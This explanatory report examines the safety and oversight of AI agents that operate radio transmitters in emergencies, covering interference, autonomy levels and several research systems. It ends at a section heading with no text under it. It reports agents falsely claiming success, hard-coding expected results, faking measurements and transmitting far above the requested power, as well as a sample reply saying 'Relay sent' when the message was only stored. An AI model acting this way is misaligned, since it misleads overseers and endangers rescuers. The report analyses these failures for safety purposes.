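# Safety and Oversight of AI Agents That Operate Radio Transmitters in Emergencies

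## What does it take to transmit during an emergency, and where does an AI agent come in?

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model or another learned model, that plans a series of steps and carries them out through tools. The tool is often a web browser or a database, but it can also be a radio. With suitable software, an agent can tune a receiver, transcribe the speech it picks up, choose a reply and switch on a transmitter. In disasters, telephone networks fail or become overloaded, and rescuers fall back on a limited number of shared voice channels. The safety of such agents matters most then, because their transmissions can drown out a call for help as well as relay one.

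### Frequency, channel, power and licence

A transmitter feeds a rapidly alternating current into an antenna, which sends out a wave that repeats at the same rate. That rate is the wave's frequency, measured in hertz, or cycles per second. A wave at 150 megahertz, in a range that many fire departments use, repeats 150 million times a second and measures about two metres from crest to crest. The full range of radio frequencies is called the spectrum. The law divides it into bands and specifies who may use each one and for what. A channel is a narrow slice of a band that carries one conversation or data link at a time. Channels on US police and fire radios are commonly 12.5 kilohertz wide.

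Two radios can communicate only if they share a channel, and many radios cover only one band. FEMA's *IS-0951 DHS Component Radio Interoperability Training*, an online course from the US disaster agency for Department of Homeland Security staff, shows the difficulty this causes within one department. The Coast Guard and the Secret Service use radios in the VHF band (very high frequency, here mainly 148 to 174 megahertz). FEMA's own staff use UHF (ultra high frequency, here 406 to 420 and 450 to 512 megahertz). Unless someone carries a radio that covers both bands, a dispatch centre has to patch the two sides together.

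How far a signal carries depends partly on the transmitter's power, measured in watts, and partly on the antenna, hills and buildings. Handheld radios have less power than vehicle radios, which shortens their range. More power extends the range but also widens the area in which the signal can interfere with other radio users.

The difference between receiving and transmitting matters for everything an agent may do. A receiver takes in energy that is already in the air, so a thousand people can listen to a channel without interfering with each other. A transmitter adds energy, which affects everyone within range who is tuned to that channel. On most emergency radios, pressing a push-to-talk button keys the transmitter, and releasing it returns the radio to receiving. In a software-defined radio, software largely sets the frequency, signal type and power, and a program can also key the transmitter.

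Transmitting generally requires a licence or some other legal authority. Fire and police departments normally operate under agency licences. US radio amateurs hold personal licences, and under the federal rules in eCFR's *Part 97—Amateur Radio Service* (2026), a licensed control operator is responsible for what a station transmits.

### One speaker at a time

An ordinary handheld radio cannot receive while it transmits, so a person who is talking can't tell whether someone else has started talking too. When two stations transmit at once on the same channel, listeners may hear a garble of both or only the stronger one. Responders therefore take turns. *Basic Rules for Voice Operation*, from Cumberland County, Pennsylvania, tells responders to listen first to make sure the channel is clear, then organise their thoughts before pressing the button, and keep the message short while putting accuracy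 ahead of brevity.

Larger agencies often use trunked systems, in which a computer assigns a frequency to a group of users only while one of them is speaking, then frees it for other groups. Users wait for a short tone before they talk. Trunking makes better use of the spectrum, but as Cumberland County reminds its users, only one person at a time can transmit on a talk group, the trunked equivalent of a channel.

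Airtime is therefore scarce. At about 150 words a minute, a 50-word status report takes 20 seconds, during which nobody else on the channel can count on getting through. Language models readily produce long text, which is poorly suited to such a channel.

Emergency users reach each other by radio either directly or through a repeater. On a direct channel, or simplex, one radio transmits straight to another. This works over short distances and needs no other equipment, so it suits a crew inside a building or a valley that the network does not reach. A repeater is a station, usually on a hill or a tall building, that lets a weak handheld radio cover a county by receiving its signal on one channel and immediately retransmitting it on another, often with more power.

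A person who uses a repeater channel with no working repeater in range reaches nobody, a point FEMA puts in capital letters for its trainees. If the repeater is working, a careless transmission takes up the channel across its whole coverage area. An analogue voice fades gradually into static as a user moves out of range, whereas a digital one may break into a few blips and vanish. Silence on a digital channel can therefore mean that nobody is speaking or that the listener has just moved out of range, and a program that waits for a quiet moment to transmit has to handle both cases.

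### Who uses the air, and who assigns the channels

Police, fire and ambulance crews carry most of their urgent traffic on land mobile radio, the handheld and vehicle sets described above. Firefighting aircraft need their own frequencies to talk to one another and to crews on the ground. Amateur volunteers also pass messages, and emergency communication is part of the first stated purpose of the US amateur service. Mobile phone networks carry calls and data for everybody else until damage or demand overwhelms them, and operators may then bring in temporary cells on trucks. Drones can also act as airborne relays where ground equipment is broken or missing, as *Voice-Driven Semantic Perception for UAV-Assisted Emergency Networks* (Saavedra, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes. The paper notes that first responders in such places still rely on voice radio because it keeps working in harsh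 conditions.

In the United States, most large responses follow the Incident Command System, a standard scheme of roles and forms in which the communications unit leader is responsible for keeping these users apart. According to Cal OES, California's emergency services office, the leader's work includes planning the technical side of communications and preparing the incident radio plan. The plan is a form, ICS 205, that lists the channels for one incident, with their users and purposes. Candidates for the role take a 24-hour course in person, on top of several general courses in incident command.

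On a wildland fire, the communications unit leader orders the air-to-air and air-to-ground frequencies, according to *Communications Unit Leader*, a job description from NWCG, the body that coordinates US wildfire agencies. The leader also calls a national duty officer or equivalent to establish which frequencies and equipment the incident has and whether other incidents nearby might conflict with it. The leader then drafts the plan so that it does not depend on local frequencies, checks it and gives it to the planning section, which includes it in the day's written action plan for the whole incident. CISA's *National Interoperability Field Operations Guide (NIFOG) Version 2.02* (2025) is a pocket reference from the US cybersecurity agency with frequency tables, standard channel names and rules for the channels that agencies share.

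A quiet frequency may belong to a rescue crew that has nothing to report yet. Scanning the band and picking the emptiest slice is sensible for a Wi-Fi router but quite possibly dangerous at a fire. An agent needs the current incident radio plan to choose a frequency.

Plans also fail, and FEMA teaches staff a routine for when they do. Staff first try the channel assigned to the incident, then the last channel on which they had reliable contact. Next they try a common direct channel, with encryption and then without, followed by a direct calling channel for making initial contact. If none of these works, they try any other means, such as a mobile phone, and finally go to the nearest command post in person. A designer could program most of this sequence into an agent, but a person would have to make the trip to the command post.

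### From a caller to the antenna

Suppose a volunteer at a flooded school radios a request for medical help for two people, and an agent has to relay it. The message goes through six stages, each of which can fail in a different way.

The first is received audio. A receiver picks up the call and passes the sound to a computer. Weak signals and sirens can obscure part of the message, and the first words may be cut off, before any AI processes it.

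Next, speech recognition software turns the sound into text. The typical error is a wrong or missing word, such as "fifty" for "fifteen" in a street address. Saavedra and colleagues measured these errors in SIREN, their system for extracting information from emergency voice traffic, by counting substituted, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. Over five short scenarios, a small recogniser on a laptop had an error rate of 13.25% on clean audio and 19.26% on noisy audio, while an online service had 11.34% and 12.30%. The online service made fewer errors but needs an internet connection, which can be among the first things to fail in a disaster. All these figures come from computer-generated voices, with noise added for the noisy audio, so they are a rough guide at best to real radio traffic.

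In the third stage, planning, the language model interprets the text and decides what to do. It can misunderstand the text, invent details or assign the wrong priority. SIREN covers the interpretation part of this stage. Its language model fills in a fixed set of fields, including the location, the units involved and the severity of the emergency, and other software checks the result. The fixed format ensures that the location field is filled in but not that the location is right, so SIREN also runs a separate program to check place names.

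SIREN also checks the sentiment of the transcript. It may raise the severity if the transcript expresses panic or distress, and lower it if the sentiment is neutral or positive. But emergency services train their people to sound neutral. Cumberland County, for example, asks for a conversational tone and brief, exact wording. A disciplined request for urgent help might therefore lose priority because the speaker followed their training. Saavedra and colleagues do not report such a case, but it would be worth testing for.

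At the fourth stage the agent makes a tool call, a structured instruction from the model to other software. The instruction might specify a channel, a power level and the words to send. The agent may enter a wrong value, repeat a tool call that has already succeeded, or act on a plan that has since changed.

In the fifth stage, control software applies the radio settings by translating the instruction into a frequency, signal type and power. The likely errors are the wrong channel and excessive power. In the standard set of shared VHF channels that FEMA teaches, position 4 is for command, position 5 for medical traffic and position 6 for logistics, so an error of one position could put a medical message on the command or logistics channel. People make this kind of mistake too. Brooks and Dowling (2026), in slides for the International Association of Fire Fighters, list a member "operating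 on the wrong radio channel" among the contributing factors from investigations of firefighter deaths.

The last step is keying the transmitter. The software switches the radio from receiving to transmitting, plays the message as synthetic speech or data, and switches back. It may start while somebody else is talking, or it may fail to switch back and block the channel.

Errors can compound from one stage to the next. A wrong street number from the second stage can be transmitted in a clear, confident voice even if the other four stages work perfectly.

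### Four levels of autonomy

How much harm such errors can do depends heavily on how far the agent may go through this process without a person. Four levels of autonomy are useful here.

| Level | What the agent does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Listening only | Receives and interprets traffic, and reports it to people or other software | Makes every decision to transmit |
| Proposing a transmission | Drafts a message and suggests a channel | Decides, and operates the radio |
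| Transmitting after approval | Prepares a message and keys the transmitter once a person has approved that message | Approves or rejects each transmission |
| Transmitting without approval | Chooses the message and the moment, and keys the transmitter | Supervises, and may be able to stop it |

SIREN belongs at the first level because it leaves all decisions about the network to people and existing control software. Listening only is the safest level for other users of the channel, but a dispatcher who trusts a wrong transcript can still send a boat to the wrong street.

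At both the second and third levels, a draft message waits on a screen for a human decision. At the second level, the agent has no connection to the push-to-talk function, so a software fault cannot put anything on the air. The third level adds that connection, so safety depends on whatever makes the software wait for approval. An agent may also work at different levels on different channels, for instance sending routine weather readings by itself on a data link while only drafting messages for the medical channel.

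### Why an error on the air is different

A radio transmission cannot be recalled, and listeners may act on a mistaken one before anybody notices the error. Some software errors are also permanent, such as deleting an archive that has no backup, but many can be repaired. An administrator can restore a damaged file from a backup, and a bank can often reverse a mistaken payment. The only remedy for a mistaken transmission is a second one to correct it, which uses more of the scarce airtime and may not reach everyone who received the original.

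No one can recover the time during which the channel was busy, either. A recent accident illustrates how a lost message can delay a rescue, although neither AI nor interference seems to have played any part in it. NIOSH (2026), the US research institute for workplace safety, describes a partial collapse that dropped three firefighters into a basement, under furniture and debris. Their officer tried to declare a Mayday, the call for a firefighter in mortal danger. The dispatch system recorded two transmissions from him, but both were unreadable, and the team on standby to rescue firefighters started late. The likely cause was a new wireless link between breathing mask and radio that had never been paired. An agent that transmits over a Mayday could cause the same delay even if every radio worked.

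An agent connected to a transmitter can also endanger people who, unlike chatbot users, never chose to use it. The officer in the basement has no say in whether a volunteer group across town has connected one, and probably no way to know. He cannot opt out either, because his crew is listening for him on the same channel that carries the agent's mistake.

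## What can AI agents already do with live radio equipment?

Anyone with a laptop, an amateur radio and a cable to connect them can already download RadioShaq, an AI agent for amateur radio and emergency communications. A user types or speaks a request, such as to relay a message to another band, and the program works out the steps and operates the radio. The code is open source, so anyone may inspect or change it. The program is also very new, with a code repository that the software index ecosyste.ms dates to 2 March 2026.

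### How RadioShaq turns a request into a transmission

RadioShaq works in a loop. A language model reads the request and breaks it into subtasks, each for a particular sub-agent or tool. A second call to a language model, which the developers call the Task Judge, assesses whether the whole task is complete and the result good enough. If not, the software carries out pending subtasks, which may include keying the transmitter. It then adds the results to the conversation, where the model can call more tools, and updates its list of what remains. This repeats until the Task Judge rates the task complete or the software reaches a limit on turns, text or iterations.

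The Task Judge rates the task from a record of the steps taken. Unless that record includes a confirmation from the receiving station, the model could rate a relay complete when nobody heard the message. Radio operators normally count a message as delivered once the other station confirms it.

Most of the sub-agents contain no language model. The transmitting sub-agent sets the radio's frequency and mode, sends voice or data, and checks the band against a regional list. Another reports the frequency, mode, and signal information from the receiver. A third records audio from the radio, picks out the speech, transcribes it, and looks for a trigger phrase such as "field station". Others handle text messages, maps, scheduling, and the list of call signs permitted to use the station.

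The model can also call four tools, which send a recording or synthetic speech on a chosen band, relay a message from one band to another, list the registered call signs, and register a new one. RadioShaq's overview describes no step after the tool call where a person must approve the transmission. A typed request can therefore lead the model to transmit without approval, which is the fourth level of autonomy.

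By default, the relay tool stores a message without transmitting it, and the recipient has to fetch it through the software's web interface. RadioShaq's *Radio Usage* includes a sample conversation in which a caller asks for a relay to the 40-metre band and the agent replies "Relay sent", although it has only stored the message. A recipient with no data connection to the station would never see it, and in a disaster that may well be the person who needed the radio. The station's owner can change a setting so that the software transmits relayed messages.

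RadioShaq's *Configuration* lists several other functions that are off by default, including radio control, transmission through a software-defined radio, digital text modes, packet data and audio input from the receiver. In RadioShaq's *exhaustive configuration reference (YAML)*, an example settings file, the transmission log has no file to write to and the voice function starts in listen-only mode. A fresh installation therefore can't transmit. However, general permission to transmit is on by default, so whoever turns on radio control doesn't have to grant it separately.

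For voice, the owner can choose listening only, confirmation before each reply, or automatic replies. In the June 2026 documentation, the automatic reply was a fixed acknowledgement that the model did not write. The software transmits "Acknowledged", a transcript of what it heard, and "Standing by". Reading the transcript back lets the caller notice a mistake, but it takes up airtime, and someone in trouble might take "Acknowledged" to mean that help is coming. The documentation also shows fluent exchanges that reach the agent through the software's network interface, but these are illustrations of what to expect rather than recordings.

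Text that the model writes may also reach the air by a second route. RadioShaq normally puts transcripts of received speech into an internal message queue, and an optional background process passes queued messages to the planning loop. Radio replies from that queue are on by default, so turning on the background process might let the model answer callers in its own words, although according to RadioShaq's own description such replies are outside its default behaviour. A station owner could check this by connecting the transmitter to a dummy load, which absorbs the signal instead of radiating it, and speaking to the receiver.

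RadioShaq's overview mentions no deployments or success rates. The best measurements of how often an agent gets a signal right come from laboratories.

### From a written request to a signal that decodes

*From Intent to Air* (Lei, Sha and colleagues, 2026) presents RadioMaster, a system that turns a written request into a real transmission in three stages. Protocol planning works out what the relevant standard requires, such as the fields in a Bluetooth packet and their order. Baseband synthesis then turns the packet into a list of numbers that describe the wave. Finally, hardware configuration produces a script that sets up a software-defined radio and feeds it those numbers.

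A receiver can decode the signal only if all three stages are correct. If their chances of being correct are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance of success for the whole is

S = p₁ × p₂ × p₃.

If three stages are each correct 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are correct about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Reaching 90% overall would require each stage to be correct about 96.5% of the time. If the errors are not independent, the combined rate could be as high as 90%, when the same requests fail at every stage, or as low as 70%, when no request fails at more than one. An agent that relays emergency calls has six stages, from received audio to keying the transmitter. At 90% each, with independent errors, it would get everything right only 53% of the time.

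RadioMaster has three parts that are meant to stop this decline. RadioWiki is a searchable library of radio standards, equipment manuals and code examples, so the model has to guess less. RadioAgent divides the work among four roles and retries a stage when it detects an error. Retries help even if the system misses some errors. If a stage is correct 90% of the time, and the system detects half of the errors and retries once, then by Lei and colleagues' retry formula the stage's accuracy rises to 94.5%, and the accuracy of a three-stage chain rises from 73% to 84%. The third part, RadioEmulator, simulates a transmitter, the path through the air and a receiver, and releases a signal for real transmission only if it passes in simulation.

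Lei and colleagues built a benchmark called RadioBench to measure the result. It has 600 practical cases and 1,000 questions, with the questions divided equally among protocols, signal processing, communication theory and hardware limits. In 400 of the practical cases, the system has to produce a Wi-Fi or Bluetooth Low Energy signal from explicit requirements. The other 200 are harder, because half give ambiguous requirements and half impose tight physical constraints. The practical cases ran on air. Two models of software-defined radio transmitted the signals, and a commercial Wi-Fi adapter and a smartphone received them.

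RadioBench uses four measures. The first is the share of questions answered correctly. General models scored between 69% and 87% on it, and RadioMaster scored 97%. The other three apply to the practical cases, and each is stricter than the one before.

| Measure | General model, 400 standard cases | RadioMaster, 400 standard cases | General model, 200 harder cases | RadioMaster, 200 harder cases |
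|---|---|---|---|---|
| The script runs without error | 24% | 88% | 26% | 79% |
| The radio accepts the settings | 24% | 85% | 22% | 77% |
| A receiver decodes the signal | 1% | 79% | 1% | 67% |

A general model could thus answer most questions about radio but almost never produce a working signal. Tools helped only a little. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had access to radio functions in the engineering software MATLAB, and 41% of its scripts for the standard cases ran without error. But receivers decoded at most 2% of the signals from Codex or from Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, so a script that runs is poor evidence that anyone can receive the transmission.

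Lei and colleagues sort the failures of general models into three types. Models misread protocols, for instance by breaking a standard's strict rules on format. They also invent software functions: one script for a Bluetooth signal called a function whose name looked right but did not exist. And they overlook the limits of the hardware, as when a model entered a desired power of 10 dBm as a plain number in a setting that does not work in units of absolute power. (The unit dBm expresses power relative to one milliwatt on a logarithmic scale, on which 10 dBm is 10 milliwatts.)

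The third type of mistake is the most worrying for other radio users. In these tests it usually only caused the case to fail, but if a radio accepts a wrong power setting, it transmits at that power.

RadioMaster's design affected its performance more than the choice of language model did. The share of signals decoded in the standard cases stayed between 77% and 80% across four different models. Removing the simulation lowered that share from 79% to 36%. The radio still accepted the settings 78% of the time, so the receiver could not decode more than half of the signals that the radio was ready to send.

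The simulation tests only signal quality: how far the received signal strays from its ideal form, how many bits arrive wrong, and how high the power peaks rise above the average. It doesn't check whether somebody else is using the frequency or whether the transmission is legal, so a perfectly formed signal on a rescue team's channel would pass. This matters less for a laboratory study of Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, which share bands that people can use without individual licences, but passing the simulation should not count as permission to transmit on an emergency channel.

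The results also come from the people who designed both the system and the benchmark. A language model helped write the test cases, and experts then checked them. The results do not cover voice traffic. Even on the designers' own benchmark, receivers failed to decode one signal in five in the standard cases and one in three in the harder ones.

### Letting the agent measure what it transmits

The finding that general models fail almost completely may already be out of date, at least for simpler signals. Lei and colleagues gave their coding agents a simulator and ran them on only one language model, Qwen3.7-Max. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) connected agents to a laboratory bench with real radios, so that the agents could check what arrived at a receiver. It tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

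The bench transmitted over the air at 868 and 915 megahertz. The first of its four tasks was to transmit a plain, unmodulated wave, and the second was to run a link that carried 100 data packets. The last two used a small tag that sends data by changing how its antenna reflects another transmitter's radio wave, rather than producing its own. In the hardest task, an off-the-shelf receiver had to accept the tag's packets. Each model tried each task once with ordinary coding tools and the hardware, and once through LoopHIL, a software layer with prepared tools for the equipment, expert notes and automatic checks.

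With ordinary tools, the agents completed 13 of 24 runs. With LoopHIL they completed 19, and the number of models that completed the hardest task rose from one of six to five. Each result could owe a lot to luck because there was only one run per model and task, but luck alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference on the hardest task. The signals were simpler than Wi-Fi packets, so the 13 successes do not contradict Lei and colleagues. They show that current models can sometimes build a working radio link with general tools when they can measure the result.

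The same runs exposed a serious safety problem. When asked to transmit the plain wave at one milliwatt, agents with ordinary tools used up to about 19 decibels more, or roughly 80 times the requested power. Eighty milliwatts on a bench is unlikely to affect many people, but many amateur radios can produce 100 watts. Every run through LoopHIL kept to the requested power, because fixed code checked the commands before they reached the equipment. The code calculates power, frequency and other properties from what the agent's software declares, so an inaccurate declaration could in principle get past it.

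Agents also reported success that they had not achieved. Shah and colleagues checked every result against the hardware and found seven unsupported claims in the runs with ordinary tools and four in those with LoopHIL. All came from the two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of these runs had the expected answer written into the code, and others produced the "measurement" entirely in software. RadioShaq's Task Judge, a language model that rates success from another model's report, could accept such a claim, but a receiver at the other end of the link would show that nothing had arrived.

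People may also use small models in a disaster. RadioShaq can run on a local model, which helps when the internet fails, but a volunteer's laptop can generally run only small ones. In Shah and colleagues' main test, the two small models completed 4 of 16 runs, and LoopHIL did not help them much. It identified the faulty part of the link, but the models often repeated the same failure.

Pursuing a secondary goal can break a working radio link. In a further test, the researchers also asked the agents to reduce the tag's power consumption in the hardest task, and the number of models that completed it through LoopHIL fell from five of six to one. The extra work used up time, and small changes in timing could stop the receiver from accepting packets. An agent trying to save a field radio's battery could have similar problems.

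### Keeping the model away from the controls

*RF Instrument Agent (RFIA)* (Li and Fan, 2026) gives the language model a much smaller role. Its agent operates a vector network analyser, a laboratory instrument that sends a test signal into an antenna or circuit and measures what comes back or passes through. The model only fills in a structured form that states the task, the settings and any risks, and it cannot write commands or access the instrument. Tested software turns the form into instrument commands, carries them out and reads the settings back to confirm them.

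Li and Fan tested RFIA on 16 tasks with a real instrument. Some tasks used an attached cable or antenna, and two used a short link between facing antennas. RFIA handled all 16 correctly with each of two language models. In one task, it correctly refused a request that would have deleted the instrument's calibration data. In another, the user asked for 25 dBm (about 316 milliwatts), and the software reduced it to its limit of 10 dBm (10 milliwatts).

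An automatic cut of that size could leave a message on an emergency link too weak to be received, so the operator would need to know about it at once. RFIA also took an average of 14 seconds to plan a task with the larger model and 11 with the smaller, which is acceptable at a workbench but slow on a voice channel where a caller is waiting. Part of the delay came from using models over the internet.

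For comparison, Li and Fan asked one of the models to write the instrument commands directly. Eight of the 16 results were usable as written, and two more needed correction or repeated attempts. The direct version violated both the calibration rule and the power limit. The comparison was uneven because the researchers judged these commands on paper without sending them to the instrument, so the model had no error messages to learn from. The two safety violations are still informative, because the direct version had nothing to enforce the rules.

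### Agents that manage a mobile network

Another kind of agent decides how much of a network's capacity each group of users gets, and never speaks on a channel. *Toward Autonomous O-RAN* (Navidan, Cheraghinia and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of one on a live 5G network in a laboratory, but does not state whether the radio signals travelled through the air or cables. O-RAN, the open radio access network, is a way of building mobile networks from interchangeable parts with published interfaces, which outside software can use to adjust how the networks behave.

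Navidan and colleagues divided the network into four slices, each a share of the capacity for one type of traffic. A large language model turned the operator's written instructions into limits, such as the minimum share for each slice and the largest change allowed in one step. A smaller language model then adjusted the shares within those limits, using measurements that arrived every second. During congestion, the operator gave one slice priority, as a real operator might for ambulance crews. That slice's data rate was about 6% higher than with the small model alone, and the slice for delay-sensitive traffic kept its average delay at 22 milliseconds.

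The 6% gain is modest and comes from one laboratory scenario with artificial traffic. The large model sets bounds slowly, and the small one acts quickly within them. This division of labour seems more useful for emergencies than the gain itself. But a wrong bound could affect thousands of callers without making any sound that a radio operator would notice.

The researchers also tested a model that identifies types of radio signal, but only on recordings, not on the working network. When they added new signal types and conditions, its accuracy fell from 91% to 7%, then recovered after about 340 seconds of further training, which required suitable recordings of the new signals. In a disaster, temporary base stations and unfamiliar equipment may start transmitting before anyone has made such recordings, so an agent that relies on such a model could be least accurate in the first hours.

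### Use outside the laboratory

Hobbyists are already connecting language models to radios. *Core Dispatch* combines handheld two-way radios, a Raspberry Pi computer and OpenAI's GPT models to transcribe calls and answer them in synthetic speech. Its developer suggests using it for emergency dispatch, warehouse inventory and entertainment. These uses require very different levels of reliability, and the developer's suggestion is not evidence that any dispatcher has relied on the system.

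The account closest to crisis use comes from wartime Ukraine. In *I plugged a $30 radio into my Mac mini*, Reddit user u/anvarazizov describes losing internet and mobile service during attacks on the power grid. He connected a low-power radio to a home computer and told an AI agent to work out how to use it. With a second radio, he could control devices at home and send voice messages without the internet. The radios run Meshtastic, software that passes short data messages directly between small radios. Nobody has independently confirmed the account. If accurate, it shows that an agent can be useful on a private data link in a blackout, which is very different from joining a rescue team's voice channel.

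None of these projects documents an AI agent transmitting in an organised disaster response or a formal exercise, and none documents an AI agent causing harmful interference. The closest to interference is the excess power that Shah and colleagues measured, but they report no effect on other users.

This evidence is too limited to show that such agents are safe. Laboratory researchers choose their frequencies in advance and watch their own equipment, and hobbyists have little reason to publish their mistakes.

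## How can an agent's transmissions harm other users?

In radio law, harmful interference is a transmission that endangers a safety service, or that seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts another authorised radio service. People and automatic devices much simpler than AI agents have often caused it, and the effect on a receiver is the same regardless of who or what operates the transmitter.

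### The wrong frequency

An agent that transmits on the wrong frequency can interrupt the people using it and fail to reach the people who need the message. In one fire that NIOSH investigated, a firefighter was lost on the second floor and running out of air. He called for help repeatedly, but his radio was not on the fireground channel. A colleague shared his air supply with him until he became unresponsive. A medical call would also go unheard if an agent relayed it on a channel where nobody was listening. Transmitting on the wrong channel can be unsafe even when the sender means to help, as when a radio amateur transmitted on a firefighting frequency during a 2021 wildfire in Idaho.

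RadioShaq checks each frequency against a list of restricted bands and, by default, an amateur band plan. In the Americas, the plan's 2-meter band runs from 144 to 148 MHz, so the software should refuse to transmit on a fire channel at 155 MHz. But a band plan doesn't show which frequencies are busy, and an amateur emergency network may already be using the one the agent picks.

The checks also depend on a region setting, which defaults to the United States. The European plan for the same band stops at 146 MHz. If a volunteer took a laptop from Ohio to a flood in Belgium and forgot to change the setting, the software would still allow transmissions at 147 MHz. RadioShaq's *Response & compliance* warns of a worse mistake, entering a region code in the wrong field. Two of the codes contain a band plan but no restricted bands, and entering either one there turns off all restricted-band enforcement.

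### Too much power

In free space, the 19 decibels of excess power that Shah and colleagues measured would extend a signal's range about ninefold and the area it covers about eightyfold. Near the ground, where hills and buildings weaken signals faster, the range might only triple, which would still increase the area ninefold. Frequency planners often assign one channel to several users who are far enough apart not to interfere with each other. An agent that transmits with too much power can therefore disrupt radio traffic at an incident in the next county, whose crews it cannot hear.

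RadioShaq has a maximum power setting of 100 watts, but its documentation labels the value "informational", so an owner who lowers it to 5 watts should use a power meter to check that the output drops. RadioShaq also has a separate gain limit, from 0 to 47, for software-defined radios. The default is 47, so the limit has no effect until the owner lowers it.

### Signals outside the intended channel

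A transmitter set to the right frequency can still emit unwanted signals, called spurious emissions, on other frequencies. A badly configured software-defined radio can produce them.

A software-defined radio builds its wave from a stream of numbers. If some of the numbers are too large for the hardware, the radio flattens the peaks of the wave, which spreads energy into neighbouring channels. Overdriving an amplifier has a similar effect. Transmitters also produce harmonics, which are weaker copies of the signal at two, three or more times its frequency. Most finished radios contain filters that remove harmonics, but a volunteer who connects a bare software-defined radio to an amplifier may not have fitted any.

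Suppose an agent transmits 10 watts at 51.7 MHz. US amateurs may use that frequency, so a check of the requested frequency would find nothing wrong. But the third harmonic falls at 155.1 MHz, among the fire channels. If it is 40 decibels weaker than the main signal, it has a power of one milliwatt. In free space, it would reach a receiver one kilometre away at about -76 dBm, easily strong enough to drown out a distant handheld radio whose signal arrives at -100 dBm.

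An agent's transmitter can overload a nearby receiver even when its signal is clean. The receiver has filters that reduce signals on other frequencies, but a very strong signal can still overload its first stages and prevent it from picking up weak calls. If an agent's 50-watt radio stands 10 metres from a rescue team's receiver, roughly 12 milliwatts reaches the team's antenna, which is more than 100 billion times the power of a call at -100 dBm. The agent could block the team's reception this way even while using its assigned channel in the incident radio plan. Command posts and shelters are likely places for this because people put many radios close together there.

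Two strong signals can also mix inside a receiver and create a false signal on a third frequency. For example, transmissions at 155.0 and 154.5 MHz can produce a false signal at 155.5 MHz (twice the first frequency minus the second). An agent's transmission might therefore cause interference only when someone else is also transmitting, which would make the fault hard to find.

### Why the stronger signal wins

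Most analogue police and fire radios use frequency modulation (FM), which represents speech as small changes in the frequency of the wave. The strength of the wave carries no speech, so the receiver clips the wave to a constant level before recovering the sound. The capture effect occurs when two FM signals arrive together. The clipped wave mostly follows the frequency of the stronger signal, and the receiver largely removes the small disturbances that the weaker one adds.

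A signal only 1 to 3 decibels stronger than another typically makes the weaker one disappear, according to *Capture Effect*, an RF Essentials reference page for radio engineers. Three decibels is twice the power. The change is also abrupt, as RF Essentials explains elsewhere, so a moving user can go from clear reception to none within a few steps.

With amplitude modulation (AM), which aircraft commonly use for voice, two simultaneous signals both remain audible, so the listener at least knows that a second person called. On an FM channel, however, an incident commander might hear an agent's weather report perfectly and have no sign that a trapped firefighter was speaking at the same time, and so would have no reason to ask anyone to repeat the message.

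Digital radios don't remove the problem. Vanderau's *Delivered Audio Quality Measurements on Project 25 Land Mobile Radios* compares Project 25, the main US digital standard for public safety radio, with analogue FM. It lists a receiver's ability to capture the wanted signal among the factors that determine whether speech is intelligible.

### A channel that only seems clear

An agent can listen before it transmits, but it hears only signals that reach its own antenna. A hidden transmitter is a station that the agent cannot hear but whose listeners receive the agent's signal.

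For example, a firefighter inside a building might be using a 5-watt handheld radio one kilometre from the commander's receiver, while an agent operates a 50-watt station five kilometres from both of them. The station has a clear path to the commander, but a ridge lies between it and the firefighter. All three use the same 155 MHz channel without a repeater.

The loss over a clear path, in decibels, is

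L = 32.45 + 20 log₁₀ f + 20 log₁₀ d,

where f is the frequency in megahertz and d is the distance in kilometres. At 155 MHz this gives about 76 dB over one kilometre and 90 dB over five. Subtracting every loss from the transmitter's power gives the power that arrives. For simplicity, the antennas neither add nor remove any. The walls take 30 dB from the handheld's signal, and the ridge takes another 45 dB from the part that travels towards the agent.

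| Path | Power sent | Clear-path loss | Other losses | Power received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld to commander, 1 km | 37 dBm (5 W) | 76 dB | 30 dB | -69 dBm |
| Agent to commander, 5 km | 47 dBm (50 W) | 90 dB | None | -43 dBm |
| Handheld to agent, 5 km | 37 dBm (5 W) | 90 dB | 75 dB | -128 dBm |

At the commander's receiver, the agent's signal is 26 dB stronger than the firefighter's, or about 400 times as powerful. That is far more than FM capture requires, so the commander hears only the agent. The channel seems clear to the agent because the firefighter's handheld signal reaches it about 9 dB below the roughly -119 dBm that a typical receiver of this kind needs to produce usable speech.

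Lowering the agent's power to 5 watts would not solve the problem, because its signal would still be 16 dB stronger than the firefighter's. The agent would have to transmit at about 60 milliwatts for the firefighter's signal to be 3 dB stronger. The building matters more, because outdoors the same handheld would reach the commander at -39 dBm, about 4 dB stronger than the agent's signal. A person inside the building is therefore the most likely to be drowned out.

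These figures come from an idealised calculation, and real ground would usually weaken the agent's signal too. A hill that weakened the agent's signal to the commander by 29 dB would give the firefighter the advantage. The agent can't easily know whether such a hill is in the way, particularly when crews keep moving.

The agent would also hear only half of the conversation. It and the commander can hear each other, so it receives the commander's request for a report, but it hears only silence when the firefighter answers. An agent that waits for a pause could then start transmitting while the commander is listening for the reply.

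A repeater reduces this risk, because an agent that listens to its output hears everyone the repeater picks up. But crews inside buildings often use direct channels, which don't go through a repeater.

### A transmitter stuck on

Listening before transmitting doesn't protect other users if the radio then fails to stop. CDC's *Career Firefighter Seriously Injured During Search Operations in a Residential Structure Fire* (2025) describes how this happened at a house fire in Oregon on 30 May 2024. Two firefighters went in without a hose to look for a child. A flashover, in which fire suddenly spreads through a whole space, burned 45% of one firefighter's body. The heat also damaged the microphone cable around his collar, which made his radio transmit for 55 seconds and "disabled all fireground communications", according to the investigators.

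The flashover burned the firefighter before the open microphone blocked the channel, but the blockage still came at a terrible time. His partner had seen another firefighter outside and told colleagues that the injured man was clear of the house. He was still inside, and he got out through a bedroom window at about the time the channel was blocked. For nearly a minute, nobody could have used that channel to correct the mistake.

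An agent could cause the same fault without a fire. If the program crashes or a cable comes loose before the software switches the radio back to receiving, the radio may keep transmitting, and nobody can tell it by radio to stop. A station with mains power and a cooling fan could occupy the channel for hours unless a time-out timer or a person cuts it off.

The capture effect makes the blockage uneven. Crews close to each other may still get through because their signals are stronger than the stuck transmitter's, while crews farther apart or inside buildings hear only the stuck transmitter. An operator near the command post might therefore not realise how many people the fault has cut off.

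### Lawful traffic that fills a busy channel

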